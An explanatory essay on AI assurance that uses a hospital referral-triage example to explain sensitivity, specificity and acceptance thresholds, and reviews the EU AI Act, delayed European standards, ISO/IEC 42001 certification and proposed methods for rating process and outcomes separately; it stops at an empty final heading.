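# Setting performance thresholds, bias tolerances and system-level behaviour requirements in AI assurance

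## What an AI assessment measures and what counts as passing

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating evidence about an AI system so that other people can judge whether to rely on it, such as a hospital buying software, a regulator, or staff who will work with the system every day. The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), and has since spread to cyber security and quality management.

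Definitions of AI assurance vary in ways that matter to anyone looking for a pass mark. The Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* adopts the British wording and adds the aim of verifying that a system operates as intended. *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, reports remarks by Lukasz Szpruch, a professor who spoke at its conference on the subject. He said that the field has no fixed definition yet, and described assurance as an evidence-based evaluation of AI against declared objectives and legal, technical and ethical requirements. Under both definitions, someone must first state what the system is supposed to do. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines assurance as discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life. An organisation could do all of this without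 specifying what result would count as a failure.

*Auditing large language models* (2023) makes a related distinction between compliance audits and risk audits. A compliance audit compares a system or an organisation with a predefined standard, so it needs a baseline. A risk audit asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what might go wrong. It can reveal alarming problems, but it has no pass or fail result. The statement "we tested for accuracy and bias" could describe either kind of audit.

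### Process, model and system

Suppose a hospital wants a tool that reads referral letters from family doctors and flags patients who may have a certain serious disease, so that a specialist sees them first. An assessor could assess process compliance by checking whether staff carried out a risk assessment, commissioned tests, and filed the results where the policy says they should. Or the assessor could look at the model's test results, meaning how often it gets the answer right on letters from patients whose diagnosis is already known. Or the assessor could look at how the whole system behaves in use, including the effects of badly scanned letters, the booking software and the nurse who reads the flags, and whether specialists actually see sick patients sooner.

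Patient outcomes can easily get worse without any change in the model's test result or any fault in the paperwork. For example, if the model flags 180 sick patients and busy staff wrongly dismiss one in ten of those flags, only 162 patients get the early appointment.

Other writers divide the subject in roughly the same way. *Auditing large language models* proposes governance audits of the companies that build models, audits of the models themselves, and application audits of the products built on them. Boban's (2025) framework for UK public bodies, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, separates governance activities from "evaluation" of the model and "testing" of everything around it, including data flows and user interfaces. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few existing approaches examine both the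 process behind a system and the outcomes it produces.

A buyer learns little from the word "assured" alone. In October 2026, BSI, the British standards body, launched schemes covering high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A buyer who hears that a product has been through BSI assurance would still need to ask which scheme was used and what it examined.

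### The referral tool in numbers

The hospital receives 10,000 referrals a year, and 200 of those patients have the disease. The tool's results for the year look like this.

| | Tool flags | Tool does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Patient does not have it | 1,960 | 7,840 | 9,800 |
| Total | 2,140 | 7,860 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of true cases that a system flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 7,840 out of 9,800, or 80%. The 20 patients in the top row whom the tool does not flag are missed cases, and the 1,960 healthy patients whom it flags are false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 180 out of 2,140, or about 8%, so a specialist examining the flagged patients would find that about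 one in twelve is sick.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The tool gets 180 plus 7,840 answers right, which is 80.2%. A tool that never flags anybody would score 98%, because it would be right about all 9,800 healthy patients.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common the disease is:

accuracy = (0.02 × sensitivity) + (0.98 × specificity)

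If sensitivity falls by ten points, the tool misses 20 more sick patients, but its accuracy drops by only 0.2 points. A ten-point fall in specificity lowers accuracy by 9.8 points. A version of the tool with 50% sensitivity and 82% specificity would miss 100 of the 200 sick patients, yet its accuracy would be 81.4%, higher than the original's.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. It points out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system predicting "no melanoma" every time could score about as well. The paper does not say that the app works like that, but the advertised figure cannot rule it out. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for UK police forces, tells forces not to use accuracy at all for tools that predict or classify, because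 it is poorly suited to rare events, and to use precision and recall instead. That seems too strong as a rule for every classifier, since accuracy is a serviceable summary when the categories are of similar size and the errors are about equally serious. Neither condition holds for the referral tool or for much of what public bodies want to detect.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that when the European Commission asked for technical standards to support the Act, it explained accuracy as the capability to perform the task the system was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A supplier could therefore meet the requirement with evidence about sensitivity, and a statistical accuracy of 98% may not be enough to meet it.

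### Metric, decision cut-off and acceptance threshold

People use "the threshold" to mean a metric, a decision cut-off or an acceptance threshold, sometimes in the same document, so a statement such as "the threshold is 0.9" can be ambiguous. A metric is the quantity being measured, such as sensitivity. A decision cut-off is a setting inside the system. The referral tool, for example, scores each letter between 0 and 1 and flags those above the cut-off. An acceptance threshold is the result the system must reach on a stated metric, under stated conditions, before the hospital approves it for use.

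Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. A lower cut-off might raise sensitivity to 95% and reduce specificity to 65%, so that the tool misses only 10 patients but raises 3,430 false alarms, with an accuracy of 65.6%. The same model with a higher cut-off might have 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, missing 60 patients and raising 490 false alarms, with an accuracy of 94.5%. Which setting is best depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a wasted appointment, and choosing a cut-off does not establish whether the resulting performance is good enough.

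A strict-looking cut-off does not guarantee a particular level of caution. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable variations of the instructions. Under every variation, any answer with a score below 0.99 went to a human reviewer. With the default instructions, this rule sent 36.0% of answers for review, and the answers it let through were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all answers. When the instructions told the model to reason step by step, the same rule sent only 0.9% for review and barely improved accuracy. The highest share sent for review under any variation was 41.0%. Yorke cautions that the procedure may read the score before the model has reached its final answer, so the finding concerns this way of extracting scores and not step-by-step reasoning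 in general. Still, the same 0.99 cut-off led to very different amounts of human review depending on the instructions.

Ordinary software testing seldom requires anyone to think about an acceptance threshold. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance for financial firms, notes that teams testing conventional software often aim for a 100% pass rate, but that a lower rate is likely to be acceptable for applications built on language models. Someone therefore has to decide what pass rate is high enough for these applications.

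### The parts of a complete requirement

A requirement that can be failed has six parts: a measure, a value, a population, the conditions of the test, the certainty required, and the consequence of failing. The ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, supports much of this list. It describes how some methods for making an assurance case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence, qualify each claim with its scope, definitions and assumptions about the operating environment.

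The measure needs an exact definition, including how the right answer is determined. Yorke's experiment used topic labels assigned by human coders as the reference. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed with one another but not with the coders. Yorke does not treat that as proof that either side was wrong. For the referral tool, "has the disease" could mean a specialist's diagnosis or a laboratory result, and the two would give different sensitivities.

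The value is the number itself, ideally with a record of where it came from. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) gives one method for setting it in robustness testing under the AI Act. The required pass rate is the higher of a floor for the field, taken from a published benchmark or standard, and the rate the provider claimed in its documentation minus a declared tolerance. With a floor of 90%, a claim of 95% and a tolerance of three percentage points, the system must reach 92%. Choosing the floor and the tolerance still takes judgement, but an assessor can see each choice and dispute it.

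Results depend on the population tested. If the referral tool moved to a specialist clinic where one patient in five had the disease, and kept its sensitivity and specificity (which it might not), its precision would rise from 8% to 53%. Leaving cases out has a similar effect. Yorke found that keeping only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed raised the default set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. A requirement should therefore say which cases count and forbid removing any after the results are in. The College of Policing also wants every machine-learning tool tested on the force's own data, however much testing it has had elsewhere.

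Conditions cover the version, settings and circumstances of the test. Yorke's eight set-ups scored between 68.2% and 70.3%, so all of them would have passed a 68% threshold, yet they disagreed about the label for 24.3% of the questions. Approving "the model" would not have specified which of these eight different classifiers the organisation would run. The College of Policing asks forces to lock a tool before using it on real-world data, for much the same reason.

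A test result is uncertain because it depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test set. If the set contains 50 sick patients and the tool flags 45, the observed sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. Someone has to decide before the test whether an observed 90% is enough or whether the result must rule out a true sensitivity below a stated level.

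Yorke read 19 UK policy documents on AI in public services and found that they rarely specify what happens after a failed check.

Boban's framework contains a sample test result that leaves out a lot: "Functional accuracy: passed (met 90% accuracy target)." Under that target, the hospital would reject the tool that finds 180 sick patients, because its accuracy is 80.2%, and accept the tool that finds none. The line is only one entry in an illustrative scorecard, and teams following the framework are also meant to write down target values for measures such as precision and recall at the start of a project. But similar lines end up in real reports. The table compares this one with a fuller requirement, using values invented for the example.

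| Part | "Met 90% accuracy target" | A complete requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity, judged against a specialist's diagnosis |
| Value | 90% | Sensitivity of at least 85%, specificity of at least 75% |
| Population | Not stated | Every referral the hospital received last year, with no removals after testing; the developers must not have used any of them |
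| Conditions | Not stated | The software version and cut-off that the hospital will use, on letters as they arrive, including poor scans |
| Certainty | Not stated | The lower 95% confidence bound must clear each value, so that a tool exactly at the limit would pass by luck about one time in twenty |
| Consequence | Not stated | If either measure falls short, the hospital does not switch the tool on, and any retest uses new referrals |

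The referral tool would pass. It found 180 of 200 cases, which puts the lower bound on its sensitivity at about 86%, and the 9,800 healthy patients in the test are enough to estimate its specificity to within about one percentage point. The never-flagging tool would fail because its sensitivity is zero. The same six parts would also work for a requirement on the whole system, if the hospital counted the sick patients who got an early appointment instead of those the model flagged. Writing the requirement this way also makes clear that a sensitivity of 85% means accepting up to 30 missed patients in a year like this one, and someone at the hospital has to be willing to take responsibility for that.

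## Why acceptance thresholds are often left undefined

A hospital that writes a requirement for its referral tool has to choose a number, such as a minimum sensitivity of 85%. Laws, technical standards and government guidance rarely specify one. Lawmakers describe the result they want and leave the detail to standards bodies, which describe how to manage and test a system but leave the number to whoever makes or uses it. The EU's AI Act is the best example because so much of the process is on the public record.

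### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that is already regulated under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The company that puts a system on the market under its own name is the "provider", and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital that buys the referral tool, is the "deployer".

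Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the levels of accuracy and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure for an appropriate level. It requires the European Commission to encourage other bodies to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

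Article 9(8) is more demanding. As Yorke notes, it requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires a pass mark but leaves its value open. Once the duty applies, a provider that decides what is acceptable only after seeing its test results will be in breach, even if the results are excellent.

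The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". The natural reading is a pass mark that includes a probability, such as 95% confidence that sensitivity is above 85%. But a provider might take it to mean the tool's decision cut-off. Every such tool has one anyway, so the provider could then comply without deciding what result is good enough. The requirement to test *against* the threshold strongly supports the first reading, though no court has had the chance to settle the point.

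The performance declared in the instructions for use does not supply an acceptance threshold either. If a provider declares a sensitivity of 90%, the hospital learns what the tool scored but not what score would have kept it off the market.

Since 1985, EU law has set the results that many products must achieve, while technical standards give manufacturers a way to achieve them. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, explains how this works for AI. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards, which their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers,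 and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including accuracy, so a provider or a hospital could reasonably expect to find the missing threshold in the accuracy standard.

### The state of the European standards

The standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a revised one of August 2025. In October 2025 they decided to let drafts skip the formal vote if national members had responded positively at the earlier consultation stage. Any comments would be held over for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure".

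The programme's first standard was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July 2026. It covers quality management systems, the procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to control its work. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the Commission's decision citing the standard took effect on 14 October 2026. As of that month, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the AI Act.

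EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that other standards will cover accuracy, risk management, data governance and other subjects. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption that its system is accurate enough under Article 15, and it could still set a bad threshold through a well-documented procedure.

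Work on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. In 2025 the drafters planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, Part 2 of a series on trustworthiness. The project page for that version, *AI trustworthiness framework* from the German standards body DIN, describes general requirements and "a method to contextualize those to specific stakeholders, domains or applications". The drafters have since reorganised the series. A July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists Part 2 as covering transparency. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date of a separate Part 4 on accuracy, more than three years after the Commission's request. The new part's published scope, on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". It no longer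 mentions a method for adapting the requirements to a domain, although the draft may still include one.

The delay led the EU to adopt an amendment to the law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026. Its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to late standards and slow preparations by national governments. According to the European Parliament Research timeline, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The referral tool would probably count as a medical device in the EU, so the later date would apply to it.

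As of December 2026, providers have no European accuracy standard to follow, and Articles 9(8) and 15 do not yet apply to them. An assessment written this year without a threshold may be poor, but it does not breach either article.

### Why the accuracy standard is unlikely to contain a number

Even a finished accuracy standard probably won't specify what sensitivity the hospital should require. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a "horizontal" standard, one written for all sectors, cannot set meaningful performance thresholds. AI is usually one component of a larger system, and the harm from an error depends on the rest of that system. In their example of a model that predicts equipment failure, the risk comes from how operators interpret its estimates, how maintenance schedules change in response, and whether repeated false alarms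 lead people to stop trusting it. The tolerable error rate also varies by field. A miss rate that would be acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

This seems right, and the difficulty also arises within a single sector. If a standard required every diagnostic tool to reach 95% sensitivity, the referral tool could comply by using its lower cut-off, which would lower specificity by 15 percentage points. Among the hospital's 10,000 referrals, that change would find 10 more sick patients and add 1,470 false alarms, or 147 for each extra patient found. Among 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where one in five has the disease, it would find 100 more sick patients and add 1,200 false alarms, or 12 for each, assuming the tool's sensitivity and specificity are the same there. The 95% rule might be sensible at the clinic but a bad use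 of specialists' time at the hospital, even though the disease and the software are the same.

Bisconti and Galisai propose a horizontal layer of standards that would specify kinds of test, documentation and evidence, and a second layer of sector "profiles" that would add the numbers. Their example of a clinical profile sets a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated ranges of prevalence, which would address the difference between the hospital and the clinic. It also requires the tool's confidence estimates to stay reliable across specified demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same basic tests with quite different thresholds. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly finds that useful general criteria are inherently hard to derive for a law covering so many techniques and uses, and proposes shared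 principles at the general level.

Someone still has to write the profiles. A recital in the Digital Omnibus says the Commission should request standards to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and existing EU product law. These standards could contain sector thresholds, but their stated aims are legal certainty, less duplication and lower costs, and the recital does not call for performance levels. It also covers only the product laws in Annex I, so it would not help with a tool that ranks job applicants. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that, with two layers, the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume the other is checking a particular control.

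Choosing the number is also a value judgement, because it determines how many wasted appointments are acceptable to avoid missing one patient. The draft European standard on risk management leaves such judgements to providers, who must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. The standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary on StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* page. The summary does not include a reason, but variation between sectors could be enough to explain the omission.

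Experts on a standards committee also have no obvious mandate to decide how many missed diagnoses a society should accept, and critics already question how openly the AI standards are being written. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission describes manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law, so a committee that wrote a minimum sensitivity into such a standard would in practice decide how many missed diagnoses the law tolerates.

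### Immature tests and fear of liability

A threshold is only useful if different people can test against it and get similar results. Bisconti and Galisai doubt that this is possible yet for much of AI. The same model with nominally identical settings can give different outputs between runs. Developers can suppress much of this variation by fixing random seeds and software versions, but the test then no longer resembles real use, where loads change and models get updates. Models can often score well on benchmarks through superficial pattern matching, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. For systems built on language models, harmful behaviour may appear only in complicated interactions with prompts and other software, so a single score is weak evidence of how the system will behave in use.

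The proposed remedy is to redefine reproducibility. A test would count as reproducible if the measured property, such as the error rate, stayed within stated limits under controlled changes, even when individual outputs differed. Laboratories would measure a baseline with all conditions fixed, vary the conditions to reflect real use, and report the spread of results with confidence intervals. Where nobody knows what the threshold should be, a standard could require a staged release that starts with a few users and is monitored closely for early signs of harm.

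Unfinished standards support the claim that methods are immature. In July 2026, the Portail Qualité data sheet still listed international standards on measuring classifier performance and on evaluating language processing as under development, along with a European standard on evaluating computer vision.

But immature test methods explain missing thresholds better for some systems than for others. Medical researchers have measured the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests for decades, and those measures are enough for the referral tool, so a supplier can't reasonably claim that nobody knows how to test it. That claim is more convincing for a general assistant that drafts letters, answers questions and summarises case files, because people may disagree about what a correct output is. Even then, uncertainty about a measurement is a reason to demand a larger margin or a slower rollout,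 and it doesn't prevent anyone from writing down what would count as failure.

Liability may also discourage people from recording a number. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the example of a provider that declares an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and sensitivity) of 0.91 in its instructions. Customers then set up procedures around that figure, authorities can test against it, and any later decline is a documented departure from the provider's own claim. An internal threshold carries a similar risk. If a hospital records a minimum sensitivity of 85% for a tool and keeps using it after sensitivity falls to 80%, an injured patient's lawyer will want that record as evidence.

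However, vagueness may not offer much protection. According to the same newsletter, "high accuracy" is an unbounded commitment, because a claimant can argue that it means almost anything. Bisconti and Galisai similarly argue that if the link between a standard's clauses and the law is vague, the presumption of conformity weakens and the risk of litigation rises. Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but the case for it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than documented decisions, so it has less support than the other causes.

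Thresholds are also left undefined because it is easier to check that a document exists than to assess the quality of a judgement. *Article 15*, a checklist for the accuracy article from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no items, such as whether there is an alert for falling performance, from those that need a contextual assessment, such as whether "the accuracy thresholds are suitable for the system's intended use". An assessor who is short of time or medical knowledge may prefer to record just that testing took place.

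### What 37 policy documents leave open

The AI Act might be unusual. Yorke looked at a wider set of 37 official documents, 19 from UK public bodies and 18 from EU institutions, as they stood in late October 2026. Each document had to concern AI used by public officials or in public services, and to set expectations about checking outputs or recording and disclosing information. They include the AI Act, the UK government's AI Playbook and a security policy from the Department for Work and Pensions. Yorke left out drafts, blogs and the national guidance of EU member states.

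Yorke went through the documents and coded each passage that set a requirement or expectation. Yorke sorted these passages by function (deciding to use AI, running it, working with other bodies and suppliers, or being accountable for it) and by whether they concerned rules and procedures or resources such as staff and money. That gives eight categories, and because a passage could belong to several, the analysis contains 4,375 placements. Yorke also recorded who held each duty, whether it was statutory, and what consequence the document stated for not meeting it. AI assistants helped with the coding, and Yorke checked every entry against the source. However, Yorke reports no rate of agreement with a second coder, so it is hard to know how differently another reader would have sorted the passages.

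Both sets of documents expect organisations to test AI systems before use, monitor them, and test again after changes, but leave important choices about metrics, reference answers and acceptance thresholds to the organisations. They differ mainly in who gets to make those choices.

| | UK documents | EU documents |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the measures and the pass mark | The public body, within its legal duties | The provider, under Article 9(8) |
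| What a public body learns about a product | A transparency record, which can omit the model specification for some off-the-shelf models | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions for use |
| Who approves or assesses the system | Mostly the body itself, sometimes through a senior or ethics board | The provider itself for some systems, an outside body for others |
| What can follow a failure | Seldom specified for a failed check | Suspension of use where there is a risk, withdrawal or recall, and fines |

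The roles in the EU column can overlap. As Yorke points out, a public authority that puts a system into service under its own name is a provider. A hospital that built its own referral tool on a bought-in language model could therefore both choose the pass mark as provider and rely on it as deployer.

The only numerical threshold Yorke quotes comes from the UK's *AI Testing and Assurance Framework for Public Sector*, which suggests that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The framework offers the figure as an illustration rather than a rule, and it would be a mistake to copy it. If reviewers accepted 41 of 50 outputs, the system would pass with 82%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. And if reviewers counted every correct answer as acceptable, the tool that never flags anybody would also pass.

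The analysis has two limits. Most of the documents are general, and the sample includes no guidance specific to medical devices or policing, where more exact numbers might be expected. An action plan for AI investment or a security policy was unlikely to specify a minimum sensitivity. The study also examined documents rather than organisations' practice, so some bodies that follow this guidance may have set careful thresholds of their own. The analysis does show that a public body starting from these general documents would have to work out its thresholds for itself.

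### Who should choose the number

There are reasonable arguments for leaving thresholds undefined. Scholars of regulation use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that require an organisation to analyse its risks and develop controls but let it decide the operational details. Food safety rules often work this way. They require a factory to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them, because its managers know the production line better than an inspector does. Yorke uses this idea to interpret the 37 documents, and stresses that discretion is not in itself evidence of failure. Yorke also cites Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum's argument that AI's varied uses and risks favour management by developers and users, provided that regulators have the capacity to keep scrutinising them.

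The gap between 147 and 12 extra false alarms per patient found shows how much local knowledge matters. A wrong uniform threshold also causes harm everywhere at once and can be slow to correct. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act will not be fully effective until August 2028. An accuracy figure written into the original proposal would predate most of the systems it governs.

The objection is that a provider can set a pass mark its product already meets. If the supplier of the referral tool uses the higher cut-off, which gives 70% sensitivity, it could set its minimum sensitivity at 70% before the final test. It would then have defined a threshold in advance and could honestly declare the result, even though the tool misses 60 of the hospital's 200 sick patients. Anyone who thinks that level is not "appropriate" would have to explain why without a published figure to cite.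 For most of the purposes in Annex III, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the product can go on sale without any outsider questioning the threshold. An outside assessor would usually review a medical device, but would have no agreed figure to use either.

The argument from local knowledge also doesn't fit the EU's arrangement very well. The hospital knows how common the disease is among its referrals, how many specialist appointments it has, and what happens to patients who wait. A software company selling to hundreds of hospitals knows much less about any one of them, and it has a commercial interest in its product passing. The argument therefore supports letting the deployer choose the threshold, or at least have a say in it. The UK documents give the choice to the public body, which then needs the statistical skill and test data to make it well.

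People who defend open thresholds have to show not only that circumstances vary, but also that the organisation fixed its number before seeing the results, that its reasons relate to the actual use, and that somebody competent and independent had the power to reject the number. This last condition is currently the hardest to show. Yorke found that the documents describe training, guidance and support, but do not establish whether organisations have enough staff, time or expertise to carry out particular checks. The AI Act requires "adequate" resources for national authorities without quantifying them. Yorke suggests a short assurance record naming the responsible assessor, the cases left out of the test and the triggers for further action. This would make a choice easier to challenge, though nobody has yet tested whether it works.

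Advocates of fixed thresholds need a use narrow enough for one number to suit it, a test that different laboratories can repeat, and a body with the authority to set and revise the number. Evidence that providers set lenient thresholds when left alone would strengthen their case. Providers have a clear incentive to do so, but Yorke's study of documents can't show whether they act on it.

The *Governance-as-Code* method is a partial compromise. It stops a provider from setting its pass mark below an external minimum, but only where somebody has published one. A health regulator could plausibly publish one for the referral tool by setting a minimum sensitivity for one disease and one type of referral. That would be much harder for an assistant that civil servants use for twenty different tasks, so the department using it will probably have to set a threshold for each task that matters.

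## What process compliance shows about behaviour in real use

A hospital that finds no threshold in the law or in a technical standard may instead look for a supplier with a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. The certificate belongs to the organisation rather than to a product, so the referral tool's supplier could hold one whatever the tool's sensitivity.

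### What the auditor checks

The standard covers an organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks the standard's requirements into 159 questions that an auditor could answer one at a time. For each requirement, the auditor looks for evidence such as a policy, a risk register or the minutes of a management meeting, and decides whether the organisation conforms. A shortfall counts as a minor or major nonconformity, and a certification body normally wants the major ones corrected before it issues a certificate.

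At the referral tool's supplier, the auditor might ask who investigates missed cases, read the procedure, and check a few past complaints to see whether staff followed it. This provides much stronger evidence about how the supplier behaves than about how the tool behaves. "Performance evaluation" is the heading most likely to mislead a buyer, because it concerns how well the management system works and leaves the organisation to decide what to measure. A supplier that aims for only 60% sensitivity and reviews the figure every month could therefore conform.

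| Claim about the referral tool | Does a management-system audit support it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier assessed the risk of missed cases before release | Yes, if the auditor saw the assessment and it covers this tool |
| Staff investigate the missed cases that hospitals report | Yes, for the records the auditor sampled |
| The supplier would notice a fall in sensitivity | Partly: the audit can show that someone looks at the figures, but not that the figures would reveal a fall |
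| The tool flags at least 85% of sick patients | No, though the auditor may have seen a test report that bears on it |
| Sick patients at this hospital see a specialist sooner | No: the supplier's management system does not include the hospital's nurses or its booking software |

The certificate's value also depends on the auditor. In July 2025, the international standards body ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a separate set of rules for the bodies that issue these certificates (ISO, 2025). Earlier certificates were issued without these rules. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links its competence criteria for certification bodies' staff to how new the market is. Better auditors make the evidence about the organisation more reliable, but they still audit a management system. The European quality-management standard EN 18286 has the same limit.

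### Scoring conformity and assurance separately

Surve and colleagues wanted to get more out of the same audit evidence. Their method is for systems in which AI controls machinery, such as robots and vehicles, and it scores every audit question in two stages. Stage A is the ordinary finding of conformity or nonconformity. In Stage B, the assessor gives the practice a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

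- traceability, meaning that records link responsibilities and decisions to the requirement
- operationalisation, meaning that staff carry out the practice consistently
- monitoring of whether the practice works
- improvement after problems
- integration, meaning coordination between management and the technical parts of the system

The assessor also records where in the system a weakness lies, for example in sensing, decision-making or human supervision. Under the main rule, a practice has "high" assurance if its average for monitoring, improvement and integration is at least 2.5.

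Surve and colleagues tested the method on an invented company, Meridian Robotics, for which they wrote policies, registers and internal messages. Meridian has validated its robots' stopping distances and has an independent emergency stop, but nobody monitors how its AI models perform in service, and its management system leaves out the network that carries stop commands. Of the 159 answers, 143 (89.9%) conformed, but only 49 of those 143 (34.3%) reached high assurance.

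The second figure depends heavily on the rule used. Raising the threshold to 2.75 leaves 32 items, or 22.4%. Averaging all five dimensions instead of three gives 66, or 46.2%, because Meridian scores best on the two added dimensions. For example, a practice that scores 4 for traceability, 3 for operationalisation and 2 for everything else averages 2.0 under the main rule, which is "medium", but 2.6 across all five dimensions.

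These figures come from one invented company, Meridian, so they don't show that most certified companies have weak assurance behind their certificates. Surve and colleagues wrote the weaknesses into the file themselves, and a different invented company could have produced 5% or 95%. They also chose the dimensions and the cut-offs, and nobody has tested whether a second assessor would give the same scores. Meridian doesn't represent a certified company either, since it had seven major nonconformities to correct first.

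A more basic limit is that even a high score rests on documents. It means that people appear to monitor a practice and fix what goes wrong, but a score of 143 out of 143 would be possible without anyone checking whether a robot stops in time. Surve and colleagues say that the method does not replace technical testing. The exercise does show that a yes-or-no finding discards information already in the audit file, which an assessor could record without collecting anything new.

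The questions were also applied to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. The public record was enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities.

Accident reports describe failures and rarely mention routine work that went well, so the findings are less damning than they sound. Cruise could not have held the certificate, because the standard came out two months after the crash, so the case can't show that certified companies fail. It better illustrates how little people can learn from a list of nonconformities about how to fix them. One major nonconformity concerned how the company communicated about the accident, and another concerned the software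 moving the car after a collision. An ordinary audit gives both the same grade, although the first calls for new reporting procedures and the second for testing how the control software behaves when a person is under the car.

### Rating process and outcomes separately

The assurance prototype from Kim and colleagues goes further by rating outcomes separately from process. An outside assessor interviews the people who commissioned, designed, built, deployed and use a system, along with people it affects, and collects data, code and test results. The assessor then rates each topic once for process and once for outcome, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". For example, on whether a tool fits an organisation's work, the process is lagging if the team never considered how staff do the job today, and the outcome is lagging if the existing way of working is better than the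 AI system in every relevant respect. A team could therefore be rated well on process and badly on outcome.

The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is a good idea because an assessor who never saw any results has to say so and can't praise the documentation instead. But a single grade blurs the distinction between process and outcome, so a buyer should also ask for the separate ratings.

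Kim and colleagues piloted the prototype on a private firm's tool for labelling business documents, interviewing four people there, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, interviewing seven. They did not collect the data, performance figures or documentation needed to rate outcomes in either pilot, so the half of the method that would show how the tools behave in use remains untried. They also interviewed six experts. Most found the separation sensible, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. This reluctance may be the larger obstacle, since outsiders seldom get access to results unless a law or contract requires it.

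### What happened to tested systems in use

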